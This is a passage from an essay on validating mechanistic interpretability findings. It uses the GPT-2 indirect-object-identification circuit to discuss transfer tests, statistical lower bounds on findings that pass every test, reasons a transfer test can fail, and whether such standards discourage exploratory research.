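| Seeds | Retrained copies of GPT-2 Small use the same seven groups of heads | He and colleagues tested five copies, but counted only the heads needed to carry the answer | Untested |
| Other models | Name movers and S-inhibition heads both help other models choose the right name | Xu found that ablating the name movers slightly improved accuracy in Pythia 1B | Tested and failed |
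| Use | Knowledge of the circuit helps someone predict or control a model in a practical task | No known study | Untested |

The verdict on the result is therefore "confirmed". The 89.5% is within the 5% tolerance that MechEvalAgent applies to replicated numbers, even though Nainani and colleagues generated their own prompts instead of simply re-running the original code. The −4.2% retained by the AI agent's IOI circuit doesn't count against this verdict, because the agent had searched for a new circuit.

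The failures depend on how the claims in the second column are worded. The prompt-variant row would pass if its claim were only that the same heads keep their roles, and the other-models row would mostly pass if its claim covered only the S-inhibition heads. The failures also depend on the pass marks, which nobody fixed in advance. With a tolerance of 30 percentage points either side of 100%, the circuit would pass on DoubleIO, but it would fail on TripleIO under any reasonable tolerance.

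Mahale's results add to the doubts about the analysis. The most common statement, drawn from 41% of the circuits, was that IOI depends on many components in early layers. The next most common, drawn from 28%, was that it depends on a few components in late layers. Mahale calls these contradictory, but much of the difference comes from circuit size, since the searches returned circuits with anywhere from 10 to 10,000 connections. Among circuits of equal size, 27% of pairs still differed in which layers matter most. This difference is substantial, but it concerns circuits found by automated searches, not Wang and colleagues' 26 heads.

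Mechanistic Validity rates the IOI circuit "causally suggestive, approaching mechanistically supported". It also marks the circuit as untested in other models, despite Wang and colleagues' preliminary look at GPT-2 Medium and Xu's later comparison. Someone deciding whether to rely on the circuit in a new model would learn more from the separate rows than from that label.

### What a clean sweep supports

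Suppose a future study tests a finding on nine models and it passes in all nine. If the finding holds in a proportion p of some population, nine models drawn at random will all pass with probability p⁹. The one-sided 95% lower bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

p⁹ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/9) ≈ 0.72

The study therefore supports the claim that the finding holds in at least about 72% of the population.

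| Models tested | Models passed | 95% lower bound on the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 3 | 37% |
| 9 | 8 | 57% |
| 9 | 9 | 72% |
| 29 | 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 59 | 95% |

Most circuit studies confirm their finding in just one model. The finding could still fail in 19 models out of 20.

The bound assumes that researchers draw the models independently and at random from the population the claim is about, fix the pass mark beforehand and report every test. These conditions rarely hold for language models, because the available models are often related and are not a random sample. In an extreme case, the nine models might come from three families whose members always agree. The test then has only three independent outcomes, and the lower bound falls from 72% to 37%, even if the families are a random sample.

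Nine random seeds of one training recipe come much closer to meeting the assumption, but the 72% then applies only to further retrainings with that recipe, not to other architectures. Bugaud's 300 fresh models have the same limitation.

The formula doesn't apply to the choice of analysis. Mahale computed no p-values across the 15,840 combinations because they are a designed grid, not an independent sample. For ablation methods, it is better to list the ones the researchers tried and how well the finding held under each.

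### Reading a failed transfer

When a transfer test fails, the original result may be wrong, the result may be right but the finding is narrower than claimed, or the test may be faulty. Researchers can often tell these explanations apart with two further experiments.

One option is to repeat the original experiment with the tools used for the transfer test. If this reproduces the original number, both the result and the tools are probably sound. If it doesn't, either could be at fault, and the two teams need to compare code and prompts.

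The other is to search for a circuit in the new setting and score it by the same measure. If the new circuit also scores badly, the measure may not work there, or the model may not be able to do the task. If the new circuit scores well and the original one scores badly, the best explanation is that the original finding has a narrow scope. TripleIO fits this pattern. Nainani and colleagues came close to the original score on ordinary prompts, and their new circuit matched the model on TripleIO much better than the original one did.

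Faulty tests are common enough to take seriously. In Xu's study, some prompts made GPT-2 Small look almost incapable of IOI. If someone had tested the circuit on those prompts and it had failed, they should have suspected the prompts first.

Faithfulness scores can also mislead. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, made controlled edits to known circuits, including the one for IOI, and compared candidates of equal size. Sometimes the candidate with the higher faithfulness score reproduced the model's behaviour less well. The paper attributes this to replacing the signals outside a circuit, which changes the conditions in which the remaining components operate. A low score in a new setting may therefore reflect a disturbance from the ablation, so a failure is worth confirming with a second kind of intervention.

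Some tests fail because they test a different claim. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two studies that reached contradictory conclusions about how networks learn group operations. A third study found that both were partly right but that their methods made it impossible to compare them. According to Mechanistic Validity's *Design Principles*, such confusion often arises when researchers find which components matter but describe the result as an algorithm. A later team then finds different components and appears to refute the algorithm.

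A score may also fall just short by chance. A circuit with a true faithfulness of 0.82 will miss a pass mark of 0.80 about 34% of the time if the standard error is 0.05. Reporting the score and its standard error beside the verdict lets readers recognise such cases.

### Does this discourage exploratory work?

Some may object that these demands would slow down a young field. Lan and colleagues address the worry that formal standards could stifle creativity or fail to suit every line of research. They argue that guidelines should be minimal and open to revision, and that researchers should drop any that prove arbitrary. They also advise against treating a completed checklist as proof of quality.

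A narrow claim needs only narrow evidence. A researcher who finds a circuit in one model can confirm the result, limit the finding to that model and the prompts tested, and mark the other rows "untested". This takes a few sentences and no extra experiments. Joshi and colleagues say that their checklist is not meant to make publication harder, and that a paper with a clearly bounded claim contributes more than one that claims more than its evidence supports.

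Whoever wants to make the broader claim is then responsible for further testing. Mahale gives the example of a company that files a circuit as part of the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. The company should have to show that a second analyst would reach a compatible conclusion, even if the researchers who first published the circuit didn't have to.

The objection is stronger for two parts of the procedure. Researchers often can't name target settings or a pass mark while they are still working out the mechanism, so the third and fourth steps make sense only once they have a definite finding to test. Reviewers may also treat "untested" as a defect, which would push researchers towards easy tests that turn a blank row into a pass. For example, testing the IOI circuit on a second set of English names would be easy, but it would reveal much less than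 testing it on prompts in which both names repeat.
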